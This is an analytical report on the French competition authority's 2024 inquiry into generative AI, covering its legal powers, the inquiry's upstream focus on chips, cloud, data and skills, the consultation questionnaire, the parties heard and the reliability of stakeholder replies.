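# The French competition authority's 2024 inquiry into generative AI

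## The Autorité's powers and its digital priorities under Benoît Cœuré

On 8 February 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence, France's independent competition authority, announced that it had opened an inquiry on its own initiative into generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video. Its launch statement, *Generative artificial intelligence*, invited anyone with a stake in the sector to answer the authority's questions by 22 March.

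An ex officio inquiry like this one examines a whole sector and ends in an opinion, an advisory report with recommendations. The Autorité cannot use an opinion to fine a company or find that it has broken the law. It can do both in other proceedings, and in early 2024 it was already using those powers on Google and on a company in the graphics card business. How the Autorité divides its work and what its president, Benoît Cœuré, had been saying about digital markets help explain why it added an inquiry in which it could not impose penalties.

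### Three kinds of work

The Autorité dates from 2009 and has about 200 staff. A little over 120 of them work in its investigation services, which a general rapporteur runs separately from the college, the panel that makes the decisions. Umberto Berkani, the general rapporteur, described the institution's work to a parliamentary committee of inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026).

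Berkani began with enforcement cases, in which the Autorité punishes anticompetitive practices. In EU law, these are abuses of a dominant position and agreements between companies that restrict competition. The Autorité also reviews mergers that are large enough to fall under French control but too small to go to the European Commission. It can clear a merger outright, clear it on conditions or, much more rarely, block it. The rest of its work is advisory. It gives opinions to the government, parliament and other regulators when they ask, and sometimes on its own initiative.

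Cœuré gave the figures for 2023 in his New Year speech of 18 January 2024, *Cérémonie des vœux aux acteurs économiques* (2024). The Autorité took 266 merger decisions and 37 antitrust decisions, ten of which carried penalties totalling €167 million. It also issued 20 opinions, up from nine the year before, but only two were on its own initiative, one on cloud computing and one on land passenger transport. With so few own-initiative inquiries in a year, the Autorité's choice of sector is a good indication of what it thinks is urgent.

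### What an opinion can do, and an enforcement case

Article L. 462-4 of the French Commercial Code allows the Autorité to give an opinion on its own initiative on any competition question. It publishes the opinion and may also recommend that the minister for the economy, or the minister in charge of the sector, take measures to make the markets concerned more competitive.

The Autorité needs only a question to start an inquiry and does not have to suspect anyone. An enforcement case requires a suspected practice and a company to answer for it, and investigators need a judge's permission before searching that company's offices without warning.

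The burden of proof differs just as much. For an opinion, the Autorité collects views and documents, hears some of the parties and describes how the sector works and what could go wrong in it. Berkani told the committee that to show an abuse of dominance, investigators have to define the relevant market, work out market shares and establish that customers have no substitutes before they analyse the practice itself. If they think the case is solid, they send the company a statement of objections, a formal accusation. The company then replies in writing and at an oral hearing, and the college decides whether there was an infringement, as The Next Web explained in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026).

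If the college finds an infringement, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its conduct. The Autorité can also close a case by accepting binding commitments, and it can impose interim measures during a case. Companies can challenge any of these decisions in court, and they sometimes win. In March 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal cut the fines in a cold meats cartel case from €93 million to €39 million (Djamdji and Nielson, *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*, 2025).

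The recommendations in an opinion are not binding, but they can address problems that are not illegal. At the hearing, Berkani gave the example of data centre operators, who may reserve more grid capacity than they need and so shut out rivals. The Autorité had identified this as a major risk to competition. The practice would be an infringement only if a dominant company engaged in it, so Berkani thought the answer lay mostly in regulation, such as checks that a project actually has its land before it can reserve power.

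This matters a great deal in digital markets, which often have several very strong companies and no single dominant one. Berkani said that when three companies share 80% of a market, it is hard to establish that any one of them is dominant, and without dominance there can be no abuse of dominance. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts fixed duties on large platforms designated as "gatekeepers", now fills part of this gap. Opinions fill another part. Berkani said that the Autorité uses them to anticipate digital issues and describe the risks in terms of competition law, without immediately looking for infringements.

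### How a generative AI model gets built and supplied

Building a generative AI model starts with chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and a few others also design their own. Few developers own enough chips, so most rent computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The developer then trains the model on a very large amount of data, mostly from the public web, which sets its internal parameters, or "weights". This produces a foundation model, which the developer or another party can adapt to a specific task with a smaller and often private dataset. People then use the model through a chatbot or another application, and each answer uses some computing power. The upstream level covers designing, training and adapting models and the inputs this requires, while the downstream level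 is the supply of AI services to users. Some companies work at only one level, but Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft were present along the entire chain when the Autorité described it in *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* (2024), the report that closed the inquiry.

### Cœuré's priorities before the launch

Cœuré, an economist formerly on the Executive Board of the European Central Bank, became president in 2022. The Autorité has published a roadmap of its priorities each year under his presidency. In the *Roadmap 2022-2023* (2022), it set out seven aims, with the competitive functioning of digital markets at the top. It promised to continue its new inquiry into cloud computing, to pay attention to the growing role of data together with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and to prepare for the DMA. The roadmap predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI.

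The Autorité published its next roadmap, *Roadmap 2023-2024* (2023), on 3 March 2023, at a time of high inflation. In announcing it, the Autorité called digital competition "a priority that warrants long-term commitment", but added that this must not overshadow the transition to a low-carbon economy. Household purchasing power was the other major theme. Sustainability and purchasing power remained priorities alongside digital markets in the roadmap for 2024-2025.

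Cœuré's main statement on AI before the launch was his New Year speech, three weeks earlier. He said that generative AI was taking up a growing share of discussions among competition authorities, including at the last G7 summit in Japan. He doubted that AI would help competition in the way disruptive technologies are usually thought to, by letting newcomers unseat incumbents. Powerful companies already dominated the field, he said, and had a grip on AI's essential ingredients, which he listed as data, computing capacity and cloud services. He said it was no comfort that these companies were the "usual suspects" of antitrust.

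Cœuré described the harms he expected as fairly classic. A company might build AI into a hugely popular application and so sell the two together (tying). It might favour its own services over rivals' (self-preferencing), or make it hard for others to get data or hire the few people with the right skills. He then announced that the Autorité would soon open an inquiry, and said it "simply" could not accept a world in which three or four players dominated AI.

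Cœuré took this firm position before asking anyone for evidence. In an enforcement case that would be a serious problem, because the president chairs the college that judges the company. It does less harm in an opinion, which has no defendant, but it raises the question of what evidence could have persuaded the Autorité that there was little to worry about. The remark also goes further than competition law. As Berkani explained to the committee, a company that has won a dominant position on its merits has done nothing illegal, and dominance is hardest to prove when there are three or four strong rivals. An enforcement case was a poor way to address that outcome in advance, so an opinion was a reasonable choice if Cœuré wanted to do so.

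### What the Autorité said after the launch

The *2024-2025 Roadmap* (2024) appeared on 27 February 2024, nearly three weeks after the inquiry had begun, so it is evidence of how the Autorité presented the inquiry, not of what led to it. The Autorité named three digital challenges. One was procedural, as the DMA's obligations were about to take effect and French law had not yet settled the Autorité's role in applying them. Another was "the eruption of artificial intelligence", with the risk that the biggest digital companies would control access to the resources needed to deploy it. The list of resources was longer than in Cœuré's speech and now included funding, processors, storage and skills. The third was the fight against anticompetitive practices by digital companies, where the Autorité had open files on Google, Meta and Apple and an investigation into graphics cards.

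On 14 March Cœuré spoke at a dinner debate in Paris. According to Marie de Monjour's summary for the publisher Concurrences, *Diner débat avec Benoît Coeuré* (2024), he said digital issues were a priority because parliament and the government kept asking for advice on subjects such as online advertising and the cloud. On AI he wanted a structured framework of analysis that would concentrate at first on the role of the large companies upstream. This was narrower than his examples in January, which had run from one end of the chain to the other. He left for later the question of whether AI would oblige the Autorité to revise its own case law in fields like online advertising, where AI was going to change how search engines work.

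Cœuré said the Autorité works partly in the world of the courts and partly in economic policy, which could be a weakness or an opportunity. To make it an opportunity, he said, staff had to stop working in isolation and use what they learned in one kind of work, such as the inquiry, in the others. The Autorité de la concurrence (2025) followed the same logic in its roadmap for the following year, writing that its opinions on cloud and AI had left it ready to act.

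### The work behind the inquiry

*The competitive functioning of the generative AI sector* (2024), which presents the inquiry's results, lists four earlier pieces of digital work that the Autorité could draw on. The oldest is a 2019 study of algorithms and competition that it carried out with the Bundeskartellamt, its German counterpart. The two authorities mainly examined whether pricing algorithms help companies collude, even without any human agreement, and concluded that existing law could handle the situations they had considered. The study gave the Autorité some experience with the technology, but it offered little help with the main concern in 2024, which was who controls the inputs to AI.

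The cloud inquiry is much more similar to the generative AI inquiry. The Autorité announced it on 27 January 2022, published an interim document that summer and issued Opinion 23-A-08 on 29 June 2023, according to *Informatique en nuage (« cloud »)* (2023). It took 17 months, while the generative AI inquiry would take less than five. The Autorité found that the sector was concentrated around a handful of providers. Cœuré said in his New Year speech that it was most concerned about pricing barriers and other obstacles that stop customers from moving to the cloud or switching providers.

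Cloud credits can create this kind of lock-in. A provider gives a young company free or discounted computing, and the company builds its product with that provider's tools. By the time the credits run out, switching providers would mean rewriting software and paying an "egress fee" to move its data. Offering credits is not wrong in itself, and they are useful to a start-up with no money. But only a very rich provider can afford to offer so many, and smaller rivals may never get a chance to win the customer. The problem is likely to be worse for AI start-ups because they need enormous amounts of computing.

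The opinion had some influence. Cœuré said that the expertise behind it let the Autorité respond in time when the government consulted it on a bill to regulate credits and egress fees, which became the SREN law of May 2024. Two years after the law passed, Berkani told the committee that the government had still not adopted the decree needed to apply the rules on credits. He did not seem very concerned. He said that the Autorité's view of credits was nuanced, and that it had feared purely French rules would force awkward adjustments once European ones arrived in 2027. Providers had already begun to change their exit fees in anticipation of the European rules.

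On 27 September 2023, three months after its cloud opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence (2023) announced that its investigators, with a judge's authorisation, had carried out a dawn raid on a company suspected of anticompetitive practices in the graphics card sector. It did not name the company, and it added the usual warning that a raid does not presuppose a breach of the law. It said the raid was part of its focus on the cloud. A legal commentary on LexBlog cites graphics cards as an example of the Autorité's market studies leading to investigations. This is probably how the Autorité came to look at the sector, although an opinion on a whole sector would not by itself justify a raid on one company.

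The company was Nvidia. Cœuré later confirmed to Reuters that it was under investigation, according to heise online in *AI: French antitrust authority opens investigation against Nvidia*. The Next Web reports that the case concerns the industry's reliance on Nvidia's CUDA, the only programming software fully compatible with its chips, and Nvidia's investments in specialist AI cloud providers such as CoreWeave, which also buy its chips. Nvidia has said that it complies with the rules and competes on the merits of its technology.

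In 2024 Reuters reported that the Autorité was preparing to charge the company. On 9 July 2026 Berkani told reporters that "we are nearing the end of the investigation", but gave no date and did not say whether charges would follow. By early December 2026, more than three years after the raid, the Autorité had still not announced a statement of objections, the formal accusation, and cases of this kind often last another year or more after that stage. Cœuré could hardly have waited for this case if he wanted to say something about AI while the market was still taking shape.

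The Google case is about data, specifically news. Press publishers and agencies have "related rights", which entitle them to payment when a platform displays their content. In April 2020 the Autorité imposed interim measures on Google over its dealings with them. It fined Google in 2021 for not complying with those measures, and in June 2022 it made Google's commitments to negotiate fairly binding. In decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024, it found that Google had broken several of these commitments and fined the company €250 million.

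According to Djamdji and Nielson, Google breached its commitments by failing to cooperate properly with the representative who monitored them. It also gave publishers incomplete and opaque information about what their content was worth, and understated the revenue on which their payments depended. It used their content for its AI chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, without telling them or giving them an effective way to refuse.

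The decision came five weeks after the launch of the inquiry, so it cannot have prompted it. But the investigation behind the decision was well under way when the inquiry began, and had already put a real dispute about AI training data before the Autorité. The €250 million fine covers all the breaches together, and the Autorité imposed it because Google had broken promises it made in 2022. A developer that had made no such promises might be in a different position. In its June opinion, the Autorité said only that competition law could, in principle, treat the use of publishers' content without permission as a form of unfair trading.

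## How the February 2024 decision set the scope

The Autorité de la concurrence opened the inquiry with decision 24-SOA-01 of 7 February 2024, registered it under number 24/0007 A and announced it the next day. The preamble to its *Avis 24-A-05* (2024), the authentic French text of the June opinion, dates the decision to 7 February, but the introduction dates it to 8 February, probably because it was announced that day. The difference doesn't matter, but both dates are in use.

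### What the Autorité asserted and what it suspected

The Autorité de la concurrence gave its reasons for the inquiry in the launch statement. It named three things that a developer of generative AI needs and explained why established digital companies might have an advantage in each.

In the decision, the authority first discussed computing power, which developers mostly rent from cloud providers. Its cloud opinion had already found that sector concentrated. On data, the authority said in the decision that companies with search engines might keep their indexed pages to themselves or sign exclusive agreements with start-ups. On skilled staff, it said the big companies could probably pay high salaries and so might capture much of the workforce.

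In the decision, the authority also raised two broader concerns. The first was that a vertically integrated company, meaning one that works at several levels of the supply chain, might be able to shut out competing foundation models or keep newcomers out of the levels below. The second was investment by large technology companies in AI developers, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's in its rival Anthropic. Some of these deals involve minority stakes, which can escape merger control if they do not give the investor control of the company. In *Artificial intelligence*, a speech in Basel on 19 March, Cœuré (2024) said that competition authorities had not reviewed the substance of most of these investments.

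The Autorité stated as fact that developers need the three inputs, that the cloud sector is concentrated and that the investments had taken place. Almost everything it wrote about companies' conduct was conditional. This is clearest in the French original, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2024), which says companies "pourraient être tentés" (might be tempted) to restrict access to search data. The Autorité gave no example of a company that had done so. Of the three inputs, only computing power had been examined in an earlier inquiry.

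The Autorité was less careful in one sentence of its launch statement, where it said it would examine "the strategies implemented by major digital players aimed at consolidating" or exploiting their market power upstream. This wording assumes that the companies had such power and had strategies for using it. But in its June opinion, the Autorité wrote that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about relevant markets or the market power of certain companies.

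### The market figures

To show that the sector was big and growing fast, the Autorité also wrote that the generative AI market was expected to be worth €42 billion in 2023, double its 2022 value, and could exceed €200 billion a year by 2030. Both numbers come from *IA générative* (Gaudiaut, 2023), a short note written for the data company Statista in September 2023. Even the 2023 number was a forecast, although the year had ended by the time the Autorité repeated it.

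Statista has since revised its numbers substantially. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), a white paper on the communications industry, reproduces the series as it stood in February 2026. It gives only $20.5 billion for 2023, less than half the earlier figure. But it gives $66.9 billion for 2025 and forecasts $368.1 billion for 2030, so the market started much smaller than the Autorité thought and is expected to end the decade much larger. Statista may have changed what it counts, so the original forecast was not necessarily wrong.

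Such figures depend heavily on definitions. ANI (2026), in *AI Market to Grow 63% to $64 Billion by 2026*, reported that the research firm Gartner forecast $64 billion in spending on AI platforms and models in 2026. In November 2026, Gartner forecast that total AI spending, including servers and other infrastructure, would reach $4 trillion in 2027, up 47.5% from 2026. That implies about $2.7 trillion for 2026, roughly 40 times the narrower figure.

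Company accounts are better evidence than market estimates. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about four fifths of Statista's current figure for the whole world in 2023. The Autorité was therefore right that the sector would grow very quickly, though its number for 2023 was probably poor. Rijo also reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, which is a better guide to where the money goes than any market total.

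Size is not evidence of a competition problem. The Autorité left out Gaudiaut's comment on competition, that the market for text generators seemed particularly crowded. ChatGPT had just under 20% of it in 2022, followed by Jasper Chat with 13% and YouChat and DeepL with 12% each. These shares are also weak evidence, because ChatGPT had been available for only about a month of that year and a chatbot's market share does not show whose model it runs on. Still, including them would have made the launch statement more balanced.

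### Why the Autorité looked upstream

The Autorité concentrated on the upstream level. It dealt with services for end users only incidentally and left AI's effect on competition in the rest of the economy for another time.

Cœuré made the economic case for this choice in Brussels on 4 April 2024, while commenting on the economist Daron Acemoglu's paper "The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI" (2024). In January he had said that powerful companies already had strong control over the inputs, and he now explained why newcomers would find it hard to catch up. Training Google's Gemini cost more than $600 million, according to public estimates. A company with many users has a further advantage because it can spread such a cost over more people and learn more as its datasets grow.

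Cœuré was "(cautiously) more optimistic" about competition downstream. Using a model costs much less than training one, and models will have many uses. A manufacturer or a hospital can also adapt a model with data of its own that the large technology companies do not have.

Cœuré also connected the upstream problem to economic growth. Acemoglu had estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (roughly, output for a given amount of labour and capital) by only 0.7%. Cœuré pointed out that even this modest gain depended on the AI industry continuing to innovate and on other businesses adopting its products. A few companies that controlled the inputs could slow both. In the same speech he said that expectations of AI were out of proportion to its current economic significance, which is slightly at odds with the market figures his authority had published two months earlier.

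The main argument against an upstream scope is that several of the likely harms arise between the upstream and downstream levels. Carugati (2024), in *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities*, cited Google building AI answers into its search engine and Microsoft adding its Copilot assistant to Windows and Office. He wanted authorities to watch search and online advertising closely because both matter so much to publishers. Marty (2024), in *L’Intelligence Artificielle générative et actifs concurrentiels critiques*, asked whether companies that adapt models for particular uses can keep the value they create or will lose it to their suppliers. An inquiry would have to look at both levels to answer that question.

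Cœuré accepted part of this, and warned in Brussels that companies could carry market power from one level or market to another. Starting upstream was sensible, because an inquiry into every use of AI would have been hard to finish by the summer. But it meant the Autorité gave the least attention to the markets where ordinary users would notice a problem first.

Even on upstream markets, the launch statement was uneven, discussing cloud providers at some length but naming no chip maker. Carugati thought graphics cards and the cloud both deserved priority inquiries. When the Autorité described the inquiry's scope again in June, it listed computing power separately from cloud infrastructure and added partnerships to investments.

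### A whole sector instead of named companies

A sector-wide inquiry let the Autorité consider chips, cloud services, data and staff together without first proving that any company was dominant. It also suited what Cœuré described in Basel as the priority for now, learning how the technology and its markets work.

Some of the most important facts were in private contracts between a few companies. Two weeks before the French launch, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had directly asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for detailed information about the reasons for their partnerships and the effects on competition. A public invitation to comment is less likely to reveal the terms of a deal, because the companies that know them have little reason to volunteer them.

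The Autorité named the best-known investments when it launched the inquiry, and the news service MLex put them first in its report that day, *Big Tech’s investments into AI prompt French antitrust study* (2024). Readers could easily have mistaken a study of the sector for a study of three or four companies.

### The argument over acting early

Cœuré based his case for moving early on what happened to search engines, online shopping and social networks. He said in Basel that competition authorities had responded too late in the 2010s, and that their cases had failed to prevent most of these markets from "tipping". A market tips when one company gets so far ahead that users and data keep flowing to it and rivals can no longer catch up, and a fine imposed years later does not bring those rivals back. He said authorities should "act pre-emptively" this time. Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels,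 found the same motive among competition authorities generally, which did not want big technology companies to catch them unprepared again.

Carugati found "no substantive evidence" that a few large platforms controlled the supply of models, or that their data gave them an advantage in making them. He noted that the website Hugging Face hosted more than 477,000 open-source models in January 2024, but that figure does not show how many of them could replace a leading model. His better argument was that if data from existing services were decisive, models from Google or Meta should have outperformed those of newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and there was not yet any evidence that they did.

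Marty set out two possibilities for newcomers like OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are independent challengers, the view he attributes to Manne and Auer, that special obligations on big companies could weaken competition in AI, has some merit. If they depend on the big companies for infrastructure or are tied to them by contract, their success is much less reassuring and safeguards make more sense. In early 2024 both had large cloud companies as investors, which made the second possibility serious enough to investigate.

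Other critics questioned the comparison with the 2010s. *Regulating competition in generative AI* (2024), published in the competition law journal *Concurrences*, described "serious regulatory zeal" for a technology that had come into wide use only at the end of 2022, and asked whether a few platforms were bound to dominate AI. *GenAI and Antitrust* (2025), an article on the website of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, urged authorities to "tread lightly". It pointed out that rules on safety, data and copyright could also change how competition develops, which makes early predictions even less reliable.

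The two sides were closer on the French inquiry than this suggests. Carugati wanted market studies to find a gap before authorities turned to formal enforcement or new legal tools, and the Autorité was starting such a study. Cœuré blamed the earlier delays partly on the long time authorities had needed to understand how digital markets worked, and a study can help with that. An inquiry doesn't speed up enforcement cases, whose slowness was the other cause, but it might mean that investigators know what to look for when a case begins.

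Opening the inquiry was easy to justify on weak evidence, because a mistaken inquiry mostly wastes staff time and companies' effort in replying. Imposing new duties on companies would require much stronger evidence. Cœuré did not always distinguish between the two in his remarks. In Basel he called his concerns preliminary, but on 28 June he told *Le Figaro* that the industry could become the "antitrust museum of horrors" if left unchecked. The Autorité de la concurrence later reprinted the remark in *Competition and AI*.

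### What the French inquiry added to the work abroad

France opened its inquiry after the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had published its first report on foundation models, on 18 September 2023, and Portugal's authority had published its own report, on 5 November. *EU Competition Authorities Discuss Regulating Generative AI* (Schiffrin and Ronen, 2024) describes the Portuguese report as the first comprehensive one on the subject from an EU competition authority, and Marty thought there was no better introduction to the subject. The Portuguese report had already identified data, cloud services and graphics processors as possible bottlenecks.

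Three days later, the G7's competition authorities and policymakers issued a joint communiqué in Tokyo. The harms they listed included tying, exclusive dealing and self-preferencing. The European Commission asked for contributions on generative AI and virtual worlds on 9 January 2024, and the FTC opened its inquiry into partnerships on 25 January.

Carugati worried about duplication and, because the problems cross borders, recommended joint studies through international networks of competition authorities. This is a reasonable criticism of the French launch, which brought no new theory of harm. Cœuré said in Basel that the inquiry should establish whether there were new practices to watch for. The agreement among authorities is only weak evidence that their fears were justified, since they had been reading each other's reports and drawing on the same experience with the big platforms.

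The French scope had some advantages. It was narrower than the Commission's call, which also covered virtual worlds, and wider than the FTC's inquiry, which covered only partnerships. It focused on cloud providers' practices, where the Autorité could draw on its cloud opinion. The Autorité also promised recommendations on minority stakes if necessary. It could now ask companies that buy computing power and train models in France whether they had encountered any of the problems it suspected.

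## How the Autorité consulted and heard stakeholders

### The questionnaire

The Autorité published its questions on 8 February 2024, the day it announced the inquiry. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Public consultation as part of the decision to start inquiries ex officio* (2024) contains 24 questions for AI companies, cloud providers, their customers and anyone else in the sector. Respondents had until 22 March and could answer all or some of the questions.

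Half of the questions were about the resources needed to develop foundation models. The Autorité asked whether respondents agreed that these were computing power, data and skilled staff. It asked whether a company could build its own computing infrastructure, what it would gain or lose by renting from a cloud provider, and why GPUs were essential. It also asked where training data came from and whether some companies had an advantage in getting data or staff. In the last three questions of this group, it asked whether the need for these resources kept newcomers out, and whether open-source or leaner models might help them enter.

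Four questions covered the competitive landscape and companies' practices. The Autorité asked who the main players in France were, whether there were problems such as exclusivity clauses or refusals of access, and whether contracts stopped skilled people from joining a rival. It also asked whether the difficulty of switching cloud providers, which it had described in its cloud opinion, affected models hosted in the cloud. Two questions dealt with minority stakes. The final six were about the outlook, including the next five years, the effect of new EU laws and any proposals for improving competition, "particularly upstream".

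The two questions on minority stakes were the most loaded. In one, the Autorité asked whether some acquisitions could have "harmful effects on competition" and suggested an example. In the other, it said that most of the deals did not appear to meet the merger control thresholds and asked whether the rules needed revising. It did not ask what a start-up gains from a large investor, although it accepted in June that these deals can help innovation. It also asked why GPUs were essential, which assumed that they were. Respondents were free to disagree, but the wording made the Autorité's concerns fairly obvious.

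Some questions leaned the other way, such as those on open-source and leaner models. The bigger weakness is that the Autorité mostly asked for opinions. Ten of the 24 questions include the words "do you think". The Autorité asked for figures in only one question, on building infrastructure, and never asked for a contract or a price list. This was reasonable for a first look at a new sector, but it usually takes such documents to show whether a suspected practice is real.

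### The replies and the interviews

Around 40 companies and other organisations replied, along with about ten associations. The Autorité de la concurrence said they varied in size and came from different sectors. France's note to the OECD (2025) put the number of companies and other organisations, excluding associations, at more than 40.

The Autorité had told respondents that it would not publish their contributions, though it might name them in the opinion unless they objected. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many replies came from cloud providers, their customers or publishers, or how many supported a particular point. The Autorité does not always withhold replies, and its website hosts *Public consultation on the introduction of a merger control framework*, which the technology trade association CCIA Europe submitted to a different French consultation. Confidentiality has a benefit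 here, because a start-up that rents computing from Amazon may speak more freely if Amazon cannot read its reply.

During the same period, investigators held what the Autorité called a large number of interviews. They relied on Article L. 450-3 of the Commercial Code, which lets them ask companies for documents and explanations without a judge's authorisation. They spoke to French and international suppliers, customers and associations, and to ministries, sector regulators and foreign competition authorities.

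Interviews can fill some of the gaps a questionnaire leaves, because investigators can approach companies that would rather not write in and press for detail when an answer is vague. The only interviewees the Autorité singled out were four competition authorities (Portugal's, the European Commission, the US FTC and the UK's CMA), so it is hard to tell how much the interviews with companies added to the written replies.

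The conversations with foreign authorities helped the Autorité keep up with their work. The CMA, for example, published an update to its report on foundation models on 11 April, in the middle of the French inquiry. The conversations were less useful as a check on the Autorité's concerns, because the foreign authorities already shared them. The FTC also may not have been free to pass on confidential answers from its partnership inquiry.

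### The parties heard and the session of 29 May

The college held its session on the inquiry on 29 May 2024, nearly ten weeks after the consultation closed. It sat as a panel of eight, chaired by Cœuré. The panel heard the case officers who had prepared the file, the head of the Autorité's digital economy unit and the government commissioner, whom the economy minister appoints.

The Autorité also heard six outside parties with a stake in the outcome: Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Orange, France Digitale and the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), a department of the economy ministry. It did so under Article L. 463-7, which allows it to hear anyone it thinks can inform it.

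Google and Microsoft probably had the most to lose. Both run large cloud businesses through which they sell access to their own and other companies' models, so new rules on cloud credits or model marketplaces would affect them directly. Both also had investments in model developers to defend, Microsoft in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. The Autorité had fined Google in the press publishers case a week before the consultation closed.

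Mistral AI, a French developer that had only 22 employees in December 2023, competed with both companies but needed large cloud providers to reach customers. On 26 February, while the consultation was open, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a small investment. Mistral would benefit from cheaper computing and fair access to cloud marketplaces, but strict rules on investments by large companies could make it harder for Mistral to raise money.

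Orange, the telecoms operator, uses AI in its own business and sells cloud and IT services to other companies, so it had reason to want cheap models and some limits on the largest cloud providers.

France Digitale represents start-ups and their investors. Its director, Maya Noël, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that it has more than 2,000 members. The members' interests do not always match. Cloud credits, for example, suit most start-ups better than a small cloud provider. Venture capital funds may also hope to sell their start-ups to the large companies whose acquisitions the Autorité wanted to examine.

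The DGE's job is to support French industry. This overlaps with protecting competition, but a ministry that wants a national champion might accept a less competitive market. The economy ministry took part in the process through both the DGE and the government commissioner.

Several important companies were missing from the college's list of the parties it heard. They included Amazon Web Services, one of the three leading cloud providers in France, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which made two of the best-known families of models. Nvidia was also missing, although the Autorité was already investigating it separately. The list included no smaller cloud provider such as OVHcloud, no press publisher and no consumer group. Any of them may have sent a written reply or given an interview. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), its later opinion on AI agents, does list OpenAI.

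An opinion has no defendant, so nobody had the job of challenging the case officers' account. The Autorité could have made up for this by publishing provisional findings, as it did halfway through its cloud inquiry. But the timeline it presented to journalists goes straight from the questionnaire and interviews to the session (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). The Autorité issued the opinion 30 days after the session. Skipping the interim document saved time, but it left respondents with no public draft to correct.

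### Where respondents disagreed

France Digitale's views are the easiest to trace because it published a study in April 2024, which the Autorité de la concurrence quoted several times. *From chips to apps, can Europe compete in generative AI?* draws on interviews with some 40 companies. France Digitale warned that GPU shortages could lead to price fixing, restricted supply, unfair contracts and discrimination. It also feared that companies with search engines might refuse rivals access to their web indexes, or demand exclusive rights to a publisher's data in exchange for advertising or cloud services.

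Most of these claims are about what companies could do. One of the more concrete ones is that specialised cloud providers with a preferred partnership with Nvidia could offer GPUs at rates "80% more cost-effective" than general-purpose clouds. If that is right, it is a serious problem for a mid-sized cloud provider, but it helps start-ups that rent GPUs, at least until the other providers leave the market. The figure alone does not show that Nvidia did anything wrong.

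Competition specialists also took part. The Association française d'étude de la concurrence (AFEC) brings together lawyers, academics, judges and officials, including, according to AFEC (2024), members of the Autorité itself. Marty mentions helping to prepare a joint AFEC reply to the consultation, dated 22 March. His own working paper presents his views, not AFEC's, but it shows what at least one person involved in the reply was thinking.

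Marty was more doubtful than France Digitale about the importance of data. He agreed that a large, constantly renewed supply of good data can protect an established company, but pointed out that, historically, the companies with the most data were not the ones that won. Companies first needed a good service and effective algorithms. He also argued that a company that drives out rivals by using data better has not broken competition law, even if its dominance then becomes very hard to reverse. France Digitale was mainly concerned with companies refusing to share data, while Marty first wanted to know whether the data gave them a decisive advantage and whether they had gained it fairly.

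According to the Autorité de la concurrence, most of the large companies played down the advantage of their private data, saying that developers could find large quantities of data on the internet and in public datasets. The Autorité replied that these companies could use the public data as well as their own, and that public data was becoming harder to get. This argument is sensible, but the Autorité did not support it by comparing models trained with and without the private data, so we cannot tell from it how large the advantage was.

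CCIA Europe submitted a fuller version of the industry's case to the European Commission, in response to its call for contributions. *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), published on 11 March, describes the European market as dynamic, with a number of new entrants, and includes a study the association commissioned from Copenhagen Economics. Because the paper was a response to the Commission, it is not evidence of what CCIA Europe or its members told the Autorité.

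### How much weight the replies can bear

The respondents were self-selected. A company with a complaint has more reason to reply than a satisfied customer, and a company with a legal department can do so more easily than a small one. About 50 replies can show that a concern exists and how a practice might work, but not how common the practice is.

The replies are most reliable on technical points, especially where several respondents agree and outsiders can check the answer. For example, several said that ordinary processors could not easily replace GPUs for training, and one thought that training would take 1,000 times longer without GPUs. That number may be off, but engineers can test the main claim, so its reliability depends little on who made it.

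Claims about prices and conduct are hard to judge without knowing who made them. One unnamed respondent said that companies adapting existing models could get computing power from cloud providers "at reasonable rates". This would be useful evidence from a customer, but it means very little if it came from a cloud provider. Several respondents accused large companies of using privacy and security rules as an excuse to keep others away from user data. The Autorité de la concurrence did not say who made the accusation or which companies it concerned, so readers cannot judge it, although the Autorité knows its sources and can investigate.

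Anonymity can also make one source look like two. The Autorité quoted France Digitale's study on how big companies could offer services or technology in exchange for data, which would make data providers less interested in talking to anyone else. A few paragraphs later, it attributed almost the same sentence to "one stakeholder". The second quotation probably came from France Digitale's own reply or from one that copied its wording, so it adds almost nothing to the first.

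The Autorité reported that almost none of the respondents had specific concerns about collusion, but the questionnaire never mentioned collusion, so this is weak evidence that there was no collusion. Respondents also had no particular concerns about restrictions on hiring, which is more informative because the Autorité had asked directly whether contracts stopped skilled people from moving to competitors.

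Even respondents' technical estimates differed, which greatly affects how hard it looks to enter the market. One unnamed respondent said that training a state-of-the-art model of around 70 billion parameters took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs "for a few weeks". Another said that training a foundation model took several thousand GPUs, and that the largest models used tens of thousands. The second respondent put the price of an Nvidia H100 at €30,000 to €40,000. At that price, the chips in the first estimate would cost €30 million to €80 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, and one cluster would cost roughly €720 million to €960 million at the same price.

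The two respondents may have had different models in mind. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Meta trained Llama 2 on roughly 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. If an H100 GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, which is a reasonable assumption, 1,000 to 2,000 of them would take about two to four weeks to train a 70-billion-parameter model on Llama 2's data, and three to six months on Llama 3's. The estimate was about right for a model from 2023, but already too low for the Llama 3 model of the same size that Meta released in April 2024, two months before the Autorité published the figure.

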